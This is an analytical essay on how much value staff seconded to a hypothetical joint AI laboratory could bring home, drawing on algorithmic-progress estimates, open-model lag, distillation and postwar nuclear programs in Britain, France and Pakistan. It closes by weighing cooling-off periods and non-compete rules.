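Know-how can lose value in two ways. Suppose Marta goes home knowing the laboratory's unpublished data recipe. Within a year, its inventors may publish it, or a rival company may discover the same recipe. The recipe would still work, but her national program could have got it without her. Or someone may find a recipe so much better that nobody wants hers.

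How soon outsiders catch up depends partly on what companies reveal, and companies guard recent work closely. Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster.

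### A nine-month lead at the historical rate

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to a figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a lead of m months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2^(m/8).

Suppose Marta's methods are nine months ahead of anything her program could learn from outside. Since 2^(9/8) is about 2.2, the program can do with 100 chips and her methods what would otherwise take 220. If she has to wait six months before starting work, only three months of her lead remain. Since 2^(3/8) is about 1.3, the program can then do with 100 chips and her methods what would otherwise take 130.

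This assumes that outsiders keep advancing during the wait. If they all stopped, Marta would still have her nine-month lead when she started work six months later. So a worldwide pause in frontier research would preserve the value of what former staff know, and a cooling-off period during the pause would achieve very little.

The program also needs time to use what she tells it. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months, so the first model built with her methods would appear nine months after she left. The laboratory would have newer methods by then, but the program would still have its model three months earlier than without her.

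The calculation covers methods, which other people can copy or replace. Marta's judgment about which experiments are worth running will probably stay useful longer than any one method, because she can apply it to methods that didn't exist when she left.

The spread of reasoning models offers some indirect evidence of how long know-how stays useful. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suspects that Anthropic's was the same speed-up, arriving late. The more common explanation is that Anthropic's coding agents had started to help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, a company with excellent researchers needed about a year to get the full benefit of an idea everyone in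 the field had heard of. Someone who had already done that work elsewhere could have saved it a lot of time, even without any secrets to share.

### How fast methods improve now

The eight-month figure covers the period only up to 2023, and newer evidence is mixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, that is a factor of about 44 over six years, so the compute needed halved roughly every 13 months.

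That is probably too slow for a frontier laboratory. Patel and Han used only public methods, and their largest runs took 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. They also point out that many design improvements were valuable because they made much larger runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. Marta's ability to keep a huge run stable is valuable for the same reason.

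They also found that the gains from data and model design were mostly independent. A returnee who knew only the data recipe could therefore give her program nearly all of that recipe's benefit, even if the program's model design was years old. This weakens the protection a laboratory gets from compartments, since one compartment's secret can be useful without the others.

The most recent data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In this November 2026 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, although he knew this would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. On its scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until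 February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Converting this into a rate for compute requires an assumption, because OpenAI may also have lowered the loss by training bigger models. If better methods account for the same share of the improvement as before, the compute needed for a fixed result now halves every 1.13 months, about seven times as fast as it did.

It isn't safe to assume that this pace will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model behind the first jump as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this reading, much of the sudden drop in loss came from a backlog of earlier work. If the drop since February is spread over those two years as well, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, a little under three times the old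 rate. The same assumption about methods then gives a halving time of about three months.

The table repeats Marta's example at each rate. The last column shows how many months of progress in methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, which is equivalent to having ten times the chips.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Value of a nine-month lead | Value after a six-month wait | Months of progress equal to ten times the compute |
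|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months (small models, 2019–2025) | 1.6 times the compute | 1.2 times | 43 |
| 8 months (language models, 2012–2023) | 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 27 |
| 3 months (the 2026 drop treated partly as a backlog) | 8 times | 2 times | 10 |
| 1.13 months (the 2026 drop treated as a lasting rate) | 250 times | 6.3 times | 4 |

The three-month row seems the most sensible to plan around, though it rests on a rough conversion. In that row, after six months away, Marta's know-how is still worth as much to her program as doubling its chips. In the fastest row, the know-how she has left after the wait is worth more than her entire lead was at the historical rate. A waiting period that looked adequate in 2023 may therefore protect much less now, unless faster research also helps outsiders rediscover her methods sooner.

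Loss also doesn't measure everything a returning engineer knows. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. An engineer who left with the method behind o3 would have taken one of the most valuable insights of the period, and the loss curve would not have shown it.

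Epoch AI did see progress accelerate on three of its four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, was steady throughout.

Know-how goes out of date in jumps rather than at a steady rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply. The flat stretch may be partly an artifact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during that time and tested the models on a small amount of data. Someone who left after GPT-4 might still have had fairly current pretraining skills in late 2025, even though her knowledge of the later training stages was badly out of date. Someone who left in December 2025 could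 have fallen behind on pretraining within a few months.

### How far behind the followers are

The nine-month lead in Marta's example is at the long end of recent estimates. The best evidence comes from comparing the leading models with open-weight ones, many of them from Chinese companies. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, based on an index that combines many tests.

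Some government tests found a longer lag. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the best open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking and related skills. By October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for those skills.

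For a while in the summer, China's lag in AI seemed to have almost disappeared. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when the British and American institutes tested it on developing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The size of the gap is uncertain because CAISI, the American institute, estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

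By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis ranking, in 12th place. It scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The publisher had changed its tests at the end of October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the old tests. He thinks the new tests reveal a gap that earlier benchmarks partly hid.

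In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. This can be consistent with the longer estimates, because a model can come within 3% of the leader on an easy test and still be many months behind on a hard one. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

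For a joint laboratory, the difference between four months and nine matters. A six-month wait uses up Marta's entire lead if outsiders are four months behind what she knows, but leaves her three months of it if they are nine months behind.

Her real lead is probably longer than the gap between released models. She knows about methods that the laboratory has not yet used in a released model, and those may stay secret for months. A competitor can also match a leading model's answers before it understands the methods that produced them. A lag of four months between models could therefore mean six or eight months between methods, though nobody outside the companies can measure this properly.

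A member country can use an open-weight model without anyone who helped build one. According to Epoch AI's list, models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A returnee is more useful to a country that wants to train the next model itself, which requires chips.

### Why know-how does not replace chips

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. At the eight-month rate, a program with a tenth of the joint laboratory's compute would need methods about 27 months ahead of the laboratory's to match it. Marta cannot bring such methods home, because the laboratory doesn't have them. At best, she can bring her program's methods level with the laboratory's, and the laboratory would still have ten times the compute.

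In April 2026, Epoch AI argued on similar grounds that companies short of compute probably cannot keep up by copying ideas. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower much more than the leader, and Epoch AI doubts that it does. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move from universities with few chips to companies with many. Leading companies also read academic papers and can study their competitors' open models. A joint laboratory would also benefit whenever a researcher arrived from a national program with good ideas.

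Some methods, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The company with the most chips therefore gains the most from these methods, even if everyone learns them on the same day. It can also run more experiments to find the next method.

According to Epoch AI, AI companies generally spend most of their research compute on experiments, as do MiniMax and Zhipu AI. This spending shows that borrowed ideas have not made experiments unnecessary, but it doesn't show how much more the two companies would have spent without those ideas.

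Epoch AI's index also shows how quickly a follower can reach the leader's earlier level. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, a figure it calls speculative, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh as much. At the eight-month rate, an elevenfold reduction in compute should have taken 28 months.

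Followers can evidently learn faster than the historical rate suggests, perhaps because they know what is possible and can train on a stronger model's outputs. But by the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored about 154. Reaching an old frontier with a tenth of the compute does not offset a tenfold compute disadvantage at the current frontier.

### Who gains most from a returnee

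Know-how matters at least as much as chips for a member that has plenty of chips but poor methods. Suppose two national programs, one with 100,000 chips and the other with 1,000, both use methods that are two years out of date. At the eight-month halving rate, they need eight times as much compute as the joint laboratory for the same result. If returnees brought both fully up to date, the first would go from the equivalent of 12,500 chips used with current methods to 100,000, and could perhaps attempt a frontier model. The second would go from 125 to 1,000, which would save money but still leave it far from the frontier.

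A company can have far more compute than its results suggest. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven and a half times its estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, at 147. Both compute figures are speculative, and companies divide their compute differently among the stages of training. But if differences in method explain even half of that factor, a developer in xAI's position could have gained more from a few people with the right know-how than from another large order of chips.

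Members who worry about leaks should therefore consider what hardware a returnee will have at home. An engineer who joins a program with 1,000 chips may be able to do little with her knowledge for years, however complete it is. A colleague who knows only half as much would be a greater concern if he joined a program with plenty of chips but disappointing models.

Good judgment can also free up chips. Suppose a program uses 70% of its compute for experiments and 30% for its final training run. If Marta can tell which third of the experiments will fail, the program can skip them and move about 23% of its compute to the final run, making that run almost 1.8 times as large. That is nearly as valuable as her nine-month lead in methods at the historical rate. The benefit may also last longer than that lead, because the program will have new experiments to choose between next year.

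### Getting the capability without the person

A national program can also use distillation to copy some of what a joint laboratory's model can do, without hiring anyone from the laboratory or learning how it trained the model.

Distillation can work with little data. Epoch AI reports that developers can distill DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI cautiously concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for narrow skills such as solving math problems. This saving is probably worth more than Marta's 2.2-fold advantage at the historical rate, and a program that can query the laboratory's model need not wait for her secondment to end.

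But the student model also needs to be large enough to retain the teacher's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a hard high-school math competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A country with few chips could run the smaller model cheaply, but it would lose most of the ability it was trying to copy.

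Distilled models may also do worse on unfamiliar work. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 struggled with hard software exploits after doing so well elsewhere. Microsoft AI (2026) considers distilled ability faster to acquire but harder to steer, though it had a commercial reason to favor training from scratch because it was introducing a model built that way. Epoch AI says that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. A program that wanted to do this would still need engineers to build and run the system.

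Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model. A company can block suspicious accounts, limit customers' queries or withhold its best model. 祁 describes American companies as trying to reduce distillation, which would force followers to rely more on their own data, compute and training methods. If the companies succeed, competitors will have more reason to hire people who know those methods.

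A joint laboratory could deliberately use distillation by giving each member a few billion tokens of its model's answers, chosen for medicine or public administration, while keeping the training methods to itself. Members would get useful models without sending their best engineers away for three years. But they would need new answers each time the laboratory improved its model, and a government that had joined to become less dependent on others might not accept that.

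## What returning staff did for national nuclear programs

Britain and France began their postwar atomic programs with scientists who had just come home from Allied laboratories in North America. Those laboratories are probably the closest historical match for a joint AI laboratory, because several governments supplied the staff, the United States controlled most of the secrets, and nobody had properly settled what people could do with their knowledge afterwards. Pakistan's program in the 1970s also owed a lot to a man who had worked abroad, but he brought home documents as well as skills.

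### Britain's atomic bomb

About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, wanted them to work as a separate group under their leader, James Chadwick, but the laboratory soon spread them through most of its divisions, where four led groups. William Penney, a mathematician, studied the effects of the explosion and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane.

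The Americans kept the mission away from the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium, which Britain would later need for its own bomb. They also denied the British and Canadian scientists in Montreal data on the reactors that produced plutonium. These restrictions were crude, but they limited the knowledge that staff took home. Britain ended the war with people who knew a good deal about designing a bomb but rather less about making the material for it.

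Cooperation largely ended in August 1946, when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It banned sharing most atomic information with other countries. Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill in 1944 that cooperation would continue after the war, though few members of Congress knew of the agreement. British scientists still working in the United States could no longer read papers they had written themselves. But Penney was already in London, in charge of armament research, and he and his colleagues could reconstruct a good deal from memory.

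The ban also gave Britain a reason to use what its returning staff remembered. A cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, partly because of the American withdrawal and partly because it feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would stop being a great power. If a joint AI laboratory cut off a member's access during a dispute, it could push that member to start its own program just when the member's staff had learned how.

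The returnees split up after coming home. The British project paid civil service salaries, and several leading members of the mission preferred universities. Rudolf Peierls went back to Birmingham, and Otto Frisch soon took a chair at Cambridge. Penney had to work mostly with people who had never been to Los Alamos.

He also had to wait for plutonium. Engineers built two reactors and a separation plant at Windscale, in northwest England. The first reactor started in October 1950, but there was not enough plutonium for a test until the summer of 1952. The bomb exploded off Western Australia on 3 October, five years and nine months after the committee's decision.

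Britain built its hydrogen bomb without returnees who had seen a working design. Two members of the mission, Egon Bretscher and Anthony French, had worked on early ideas for one at Los Alamos, but American scientists did not find the approach that worked until 1951, long after the two had left. The British cabinet approved the project in July 1954, and the first successful test came three years and four months later, in November 1957. This was faster than Britain's atomic bomb project, which did have returnees who had seen a working design. By the 1950s Britain had plants and an experienced team of its own, which seem to have mattered more than returnees' knowledge.

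### The French in Montreal

The record of the French scientists covers leaving in more detail. *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945* (Delime, 2022) follows five of them through letters, diaries, contracts and interviews. Pierre Auger, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Jules Guéron, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski all worked at some point for the wartime laboratory that Britain and Canada ran together in Montreal. Halban and Kowarski had belonged to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, one of the best in the world on chain reactions until the German invasion. They escaped to England in June 1940 with the team's heavy water, a rare form of water that some reactors need.

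Kowarski behaved much like someone on secondment. In the Nuclear Museum's *Lew Kowarski’s Interview*, recorded in 1964, he said he had left France on an official mission and went back because his country expected something in return.

Free French officials also influenced what the exiles learned. Louis Rapkine, who organized their scientific mission, arranged for Goldschmidt to work in Chicago with the plutonium chemist Glenn Seaborg, according to Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a summary of Delime's research. Goldschmidt then took what he learned there to Montreal. A ministry that lends people to a joint AI laboratory could similarly encourage them to apply to teams whose skills it lacks.

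### The argument over letting them go

In September 1942, Britain signed contracts with Halban and Kowarski under which Britain and France would exchange rights to atomic patents. The US government did not see the terms until late 1944, after Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's atomic work, had let Halban visit Joliot in Paris. Groves thought the contracts obliged Britain to give France vital information, and he accused Anderson of deliberately concealing this. The members of a joint laboratory could easily have the same quarrel if one of them made private promises to staff.

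Joliot had joined the Communist Party during the war. According to the historian Robert S. Norris, people suspected that the French would go home and tell him everything they knew, and that Moscow would learn it through him (*Robert S. Norris's Interview*, Voices of the Manhattan Project, 2018).

An American memorandum of January 1945 listed what the four French scientists still in the project might know. It also listed what the United States planned to publish anyway after using the bomb. Comparing two such lists is a sensible way to assess a staff member's departure.

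Dismissing the French scientists immediately would keep them from learning more, but it would also hurt the Canadian project and give Joliot their help sooner. Groves wanted to remove Halban and keep the other three in Canada. If Joliot refused the terms the Allies were about to offer France, Groves recommended detaining all four and preventing them from communicating with anyone, which he called "the only way to preserve security". He was right in a narrow sense, since nothing milder reliably stops people from passing on what they know. The British representatives wondered what the legal basis for detention would be.

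The joint committee overseeing the project settled for much less. Halban left the laboratory on 1 April 1945 and promised to stay in the United States until at least January 1946. He couldn't find a university laboratory that would take him, so he did some basic research at home at his own expense. Guéron, Goldschmidt and Kowarski kept working.

The British government worried more about driving France toward the Soviet Union, which Joliot told Anderson would happen if the Allies shut France out. Anderson proposed an atomic alliance with France in March 1945, but Churchill flatly refused. Delime thinks the two governments put great effort into a problem that hardly existed. The French government had not asked for anything, and Joliot seemed content to wait for several well-trained researchers to come home.

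American security officers were also concentrating on the wrong people. They worried more readily about the French, who were open about wanting to go home. Meanwhile, Fuchs, whom British security had cleared, was passing secrets from Los Alamos. In August 1945, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Montreal, gave a Soviet contact a sample of a rare form of uranium that he had stolen from the chemistry laboratory.

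### What the French promised and what they took

All of them had promised, on joining the project, not to disclose what they learned there. John Cockcroft, the British physicist who by then ran the Montreal laboratory, interpreted the promise generously. He arranged for Kowarski to spend his last weeks in the library, supposedly to reflect on what was secret, and told him to take no written documents to France. When Kowarski asked what counted as a document, Cockcroft said it meant a few consecutive sheets of writing, and he saw no harm in a pocket diary with some words to jog the memory. Guéron took home a school exercise book with more than a hundred pages of data and diagrams, which seems to be a document even by Cockcroft's definition.

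The official rules were also unclear. In December 1945, Cockcroft wrote to Guéron and Kowarski that he expected them to be able to use their knowledge in France. In January he added that nobody would demand strict observance of the secrecy oath, provided they kept the information within official circles. Both men sailed from North America that month, while they still had his written assurances. On 31 January Cockcroft withdrew both letters, saying he had been misinformed, and a few days later Anderson reminded the two men that their original promise of secrecy still stood.

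On 19 December 1945, Cockcroft gave Goldschmidt a new one-year contract as director of chemistry, at twice his previous pay. On New Year's Day, Goldschmidt heard that Washington wanted him dismissed. Groves later told him that he could have stayed if he had agreed to remain in North America for five years and cut all ties with the French government and research bodies. He left on 20 January 1946. By forcing him out, Groves kept him from seeing a new plutonium plant start up, but also sent France an experienced plutonium chemist almost a year early.

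Auger is the only one whose new job the British formally approved in advance. In September 1945 he asked whether they would object if he helped lead France's new Atomic Energy Commission. Wallace Akers, who directed the British project, strongly recommended agreeing. Auger opposed a French bomb, and Akers thought cooperation would be much harder if the post went to a physicist who wanted one. The members of a joint AI laboratory might likewise prefer that a safety-minded returnee run a national program, even if they would rather the program did not exist.

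### Three years to a French reactor

Joliot, who became the commission's scientific head, decided in March 1946 that he wanted a reactor nearly identical to one Kowarski had seen in Chicago in 1944. The reactor needed a large amount of very pure uranium metal, which French industry had never produced.

One member of the French team, Kowarski, had recently seen how to make uranium metal. Shortly before he left the British payroll, Cockcroft had sent him to a factory near Liverpool to report on its methods. Kowarski understood that Cockcroft wanted him to learn as much as he could before going home. But the French commission gave Kowarski other responsibilities and put Guéron in charge of chemistry. Guéron gave the job of producing the metal to a company that made little progress.

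By the summer of 1947, Goldschmidt had lost patience and suggested a simpler reactor that would produce almost no power and could run on uranium oxide. He expected this to save two years. The new design closely resembled ZEEP, a small reactor that Kowarski's team had built in Canada. It also relied on a suggestion from Bruno Pontecorvo, a former Montreal colleague who never joined the commission. Some of Montreal's know-how therefore reached France through someone other than returning staff.

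The French reactor, called ZOE, started on 15 December 1948. Kowarski's team had taken ZEEP from official proposal to working reactor in 11 months. ZOE took less than 16 months from the start of construction, in a country still recovering from the war. The commission, founded three years earlier, had spent most of that time finding materials, setting up laboratories and pursuing a design that France could not yet build.

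Guéron later complained that he, Goldschmidt and Kowarski were the ones who knew how to do the work, but that their superiors were not very interested in learning it. He thought Joliot resented that science had advanced without him. Marta might get a similar reception if the chief of her home program had fallen behind over the same three years.

Kowarski passed on a lot to younger colleagues. In a 1971 interview (*Lew Kowarski*, American Institute of Physics), he estimated that a large part of France's advanced nuclear community were people he had recruited, appointed or first told about the wartime work. He was not a neutral judge of his own influence, but he had led the team that built both ZEEP and ZOE.

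Theatrum Belli goes too far in crediting the result almost entirely to five men, including Halban. Guéron, Goldschmidt and Kowarski had let Joliot know they did not want to work with Halban. Halban took a post at Oxford in 1946 and did not return to France until 1954.

France tested its first bomb in February 1960, more than 11 years after ZOE. French governments did not commit to building one until the mid-1950s, so most of the delay had little to do with know-how. By then, France was also helping other countries. The Nuclear Museum's biography of Goldschmidt links his career to the negotiations that led to Israel's nuclear facility at Dimona. Israel did not exist when the Montreal laboratory was running, and none of the laboratory's members had agreed to share anything with it.

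### A. Q. Khan

In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together through a consortium called Urenco. Two years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a Belgian doctorate, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He learned about uranium enrichment through that job.

Khan was supposed to see only part of the technology. But he was good at languages, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the consortium's Dutch site translating German papers on a newer design. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help. In October 1975, after he aroused suspicion, his employer moved him to less sensitive work. He went to Pakistan in December, apparently on holiday, and stayed.

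Khan had copies of designs, the names of Urenco's suppliers and more than three years' experience, but he still wrote to former colleagues for more information. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 for those letters. An appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons. His requests suggest that even the stolen papers left a lot out, as one would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge.

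Pakistan had a determined government and some trained scientists, but its industry could not make many of the precise components Khan needed, so he bought them abroad. He often used the companies that supplied Urenco. He got his own laboratory in July 1976, and it enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978. By most accounts, Pakistan could have built a bomb by the mid-1980s, though it did not test one until 1998.

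Khan's case is a poor guide to what an honest returnee can do. He was not on secondment, and Pakistan did not belong to Urenco. He brought back papers and contacts as well as experience, so it is impossible to tell how far he would have got with the experience alone. He also had a great deal of help, despite the credit he later claimed. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, a rival organization, did much of the work on the weapon itself, and China reportedly supplied a design.

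A rule about what staff may do after leaving would hardly have stopped A. Q. Khan, because he was willing to break the rules that already applied to him and lived beyond the reach of Dutch courts. Urenco could have done more to stop him by checking who was translating its documents. A joint AI laboratory that hires contractors would have the same weakness, and they might pose a greater risk than its own departing staff.

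### How much time did they save?

The dates of these projects are well known, but estimating how long each would have taken without returnees is mostly guesswork. Groves predicted that France would need 15 years to build a reactor, and it took about three. The 12-year difference may reflect a bad forecast rather than time the returnees saved, because Groves based his prediction on a low opinion of French organization.

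Other experts misjudged such projects too. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, visited ZOE in the spring of 1948 and doubted that it would be ready within two years, but it was ready that December. During the war, British specialists had examined plans for an American uranium plant and thought it almost impossible for the plant to reach full production before the end of 1946. It was producing enriched uranium by June 1945.

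The durations themselves are more reliable.

| Project | Relevant experience from elsewhere | Start | First success | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEEP, Canada | Kowarski had visited a larger reactor in Chicago | October 1944 | September 1945 | 11 months |
| ZOE, France | Kowarski's team had built ZEEP | September 1947 | December 1948 | Under 16 months |
| British atomic bomb | Penney and others had worked at Los Alamos | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
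| British hydrogen bomb | Nobody had worked on a successful one | July 1954 | November 1957 | 3 years 4 months |
| Pakistani enrichment | Khan had worked for a Urenco contractor | July 1976 | 1978, in small amounts | About 2 years |

The projects are too different to rank, but having people with relevant experience clearly did not guarantee speed. The Soviet Union, copying from a stolen description, beat Britain to the bomb by three years without any returnees from Los Alamos. Stalin gave the work enormous resources, whereas Britain was nearly bankrupt.

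Know-how also saves less time when a project has to wait for something else. Suppose a country builds its plants and designs a weapon at the same time, and needs both to finish. If the plants take five and a half years and inexperienced designers would need seven, the project takes seven years. If returnees cut the design work to four years, the project still takes five and a half, so saving three years of design work brings the bomb forward by only a year and a half.

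Plutonium supply probably limited how soon Britain could test a bomb. Enough plutonium became available only a few months before the first test, so Penney's team could not have tested a bomb much sooner even if it had known far more.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A national AI program that owns or can rent a large data center already has its equivalent of a nuclear plant. P is then close to zero, and if a returnee saves three years of work, the program gets its result three years sooner. The nuclear record therefore probably understates how much returnees could help a country with plenty of chips, but it is a better guide for a country with few.

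*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Several of them compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium that weapons need, since all are physical, scarce and essential. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and they have many innocent uses. Model weights also have no real nuclear equivalent, because copying them reproduces the model itself, whereas Khan still had to build every machine after copying its drawing.

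Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it can also show which policies won't work for AI. Her example is the philosopher Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos's, and that rivals would stay close behind. His evidence concerned spies, and honest returnees would presumably add to the leakage.

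A more serious difference is that AI knowledge goes out of date faster. Penney's knowledge was about seven years old when Britain tested its bomb, and it was still good enough. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has historically halved every eight months. At that rate, seven-year-old methods need about 1,400 times as much compute as current ones. An AI returnee whose program spent several years building data centers would have to relearn most of the methods.

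Being behind also matters less in nuclear weapons than in AI. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb the month after Britain's first atomic test, so Britain was years behind when it succeeded. It was still a nuclear power, because even an outdated atomic bomb can destroy a city. A country that trained an AI model only as good as those of seven years earlier would gain very little. Members of a joint laboratory mostly want to know how close returning staff could bring a national program to the current frontier, and that frontier moves faster than the target of any atomic project did.

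Dangerous AI capabilities, such as help with designing a pathogen, may be an exception. A national program that gained such a capability years late, with a returnee's help, would be much more like Britain in 1952.

Atomic scientists also had very few possible employers, because only governments built bombs. Penney could work for the British state on a civil servant's salary or do something else. Groves could at least guess where the French scientists would go, and he had to negotiate with only three or four governments. Marta's knowledge would be useful to dozens of companies in many countries, and some of those companies pay far better than any ministry. Her government might find it as hard to get her back as the other members would find it to keep her away.

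## Cooling-off periods and non-compete duties

The Allies never settled what the French scientists in Montreal could do after they left, so officials argued over each departure separately. A joint AI laboratory could write rules into every contract before anyone starts work, restricting what departing staff may say, what work they may do, or both.

Under a secrecy duty, Marta might promise not to reveal or use the laboratory's data recipe. A non-compete duty is a promise not to work for a rival, or on rival work, after leaving. It could keep Marta from using her skill at rescuing training runs, which a secrecy duty cannot cover because she can't put it into words. It would also keep her from using what she already knew when she joined.

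Companies like non-competes partly because secrecy duties are hard to enforce. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) explains that a broken secrecy promise can be difficult to detect or prove. An employer can usually find out where a former engineer works, but not what she says in meetings there.

### How a laboratory might write the rules

A cooling-off period can take two forms. Under garden leave, a departing employee stays employed at full salary but does no work. Under a time-limited non-compete duty, she has left and may work elsewhere, but may not take certain jobs until the duty expires. The table shows hypothetical wording that a laboratory might use for these rules, and for a secrecy duty, in Marta's case.

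| | Secrecy duty | Garden leave | Non-compete duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Marta may not do | Reveal or use the data recipe | Work for anyone else | Work on training runs above 10^25 FLOP |
| For how long | Until the recipe is public | Six months | The next six months |
| Pay | None | Full salary | Half her salary, unless another job pays more |
| Who can make an exception | The laboratory's directors | The laboratory's directors | A committee of the other members |
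| Who might notice a breach | An engineer who recognizes the recipe | The laboratory, if she turns up on another payroll | Her new colleagues, or inspectors |

A company can list the competitors its staff may not join. If a joint laboratory listed national programs in the same way, a researcher could not go home to adapt a model for hospitals, even though that work is harmless and may be what her country paid for. A rule that restricted tasks instead of employers would allow that job, but it would be harder to enforce because a colleague could ask for her help with a failing training run, by phone or in person, and no inspector would notice.

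Exceptions are another weak point. Marta's own country should not decide whether she may start early. But if the other members vote, they may trade favors. Germany might approve a Korean exception this year and expect Korea's vote next year. The laboratory could make such trades more embarrassing by publishing every exception along with the votes.

Garden leave is also hard to combine with secondment. Marta's ministry expects her back on a set date, so the laboratory would have to extend her posting by a year to keep her idle. The ministry would be without her for four years but gain only three years of training. It might reasonably ask the laboratory to let her spend the fourth year teaching or working on safety tests that need no secret methods.

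### What a year's leave would cost

Garden leave is cheap compared with training models. Paying 100 leavers $500,000 each for a year's leave would cost $50 million. By Abecassis and colleagues' projections, that is less than 5% of the cost of one leading training run in 2026 and less than 1% of the cost of one in 2028.

The bill would rise if the laboratory matched what AI companies pay their best people. If ten of the 100 earned $5 million a year, the bill would be $95 million, which is still affordable.

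The benefit of paying Marta $500,000 to stay at home is less clear. At the historical rate of progress, her nine-month lead would more than double what a program could achieve with $100 million of compute. Members who wanted to prevent this would willingly pay her until outsiders had caught up.

But other departing staff know many of the same things. If 20 of them know the data recipe and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret during the year, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The recipe would probably leak even though the laboratory had paid 20 people to protect it.

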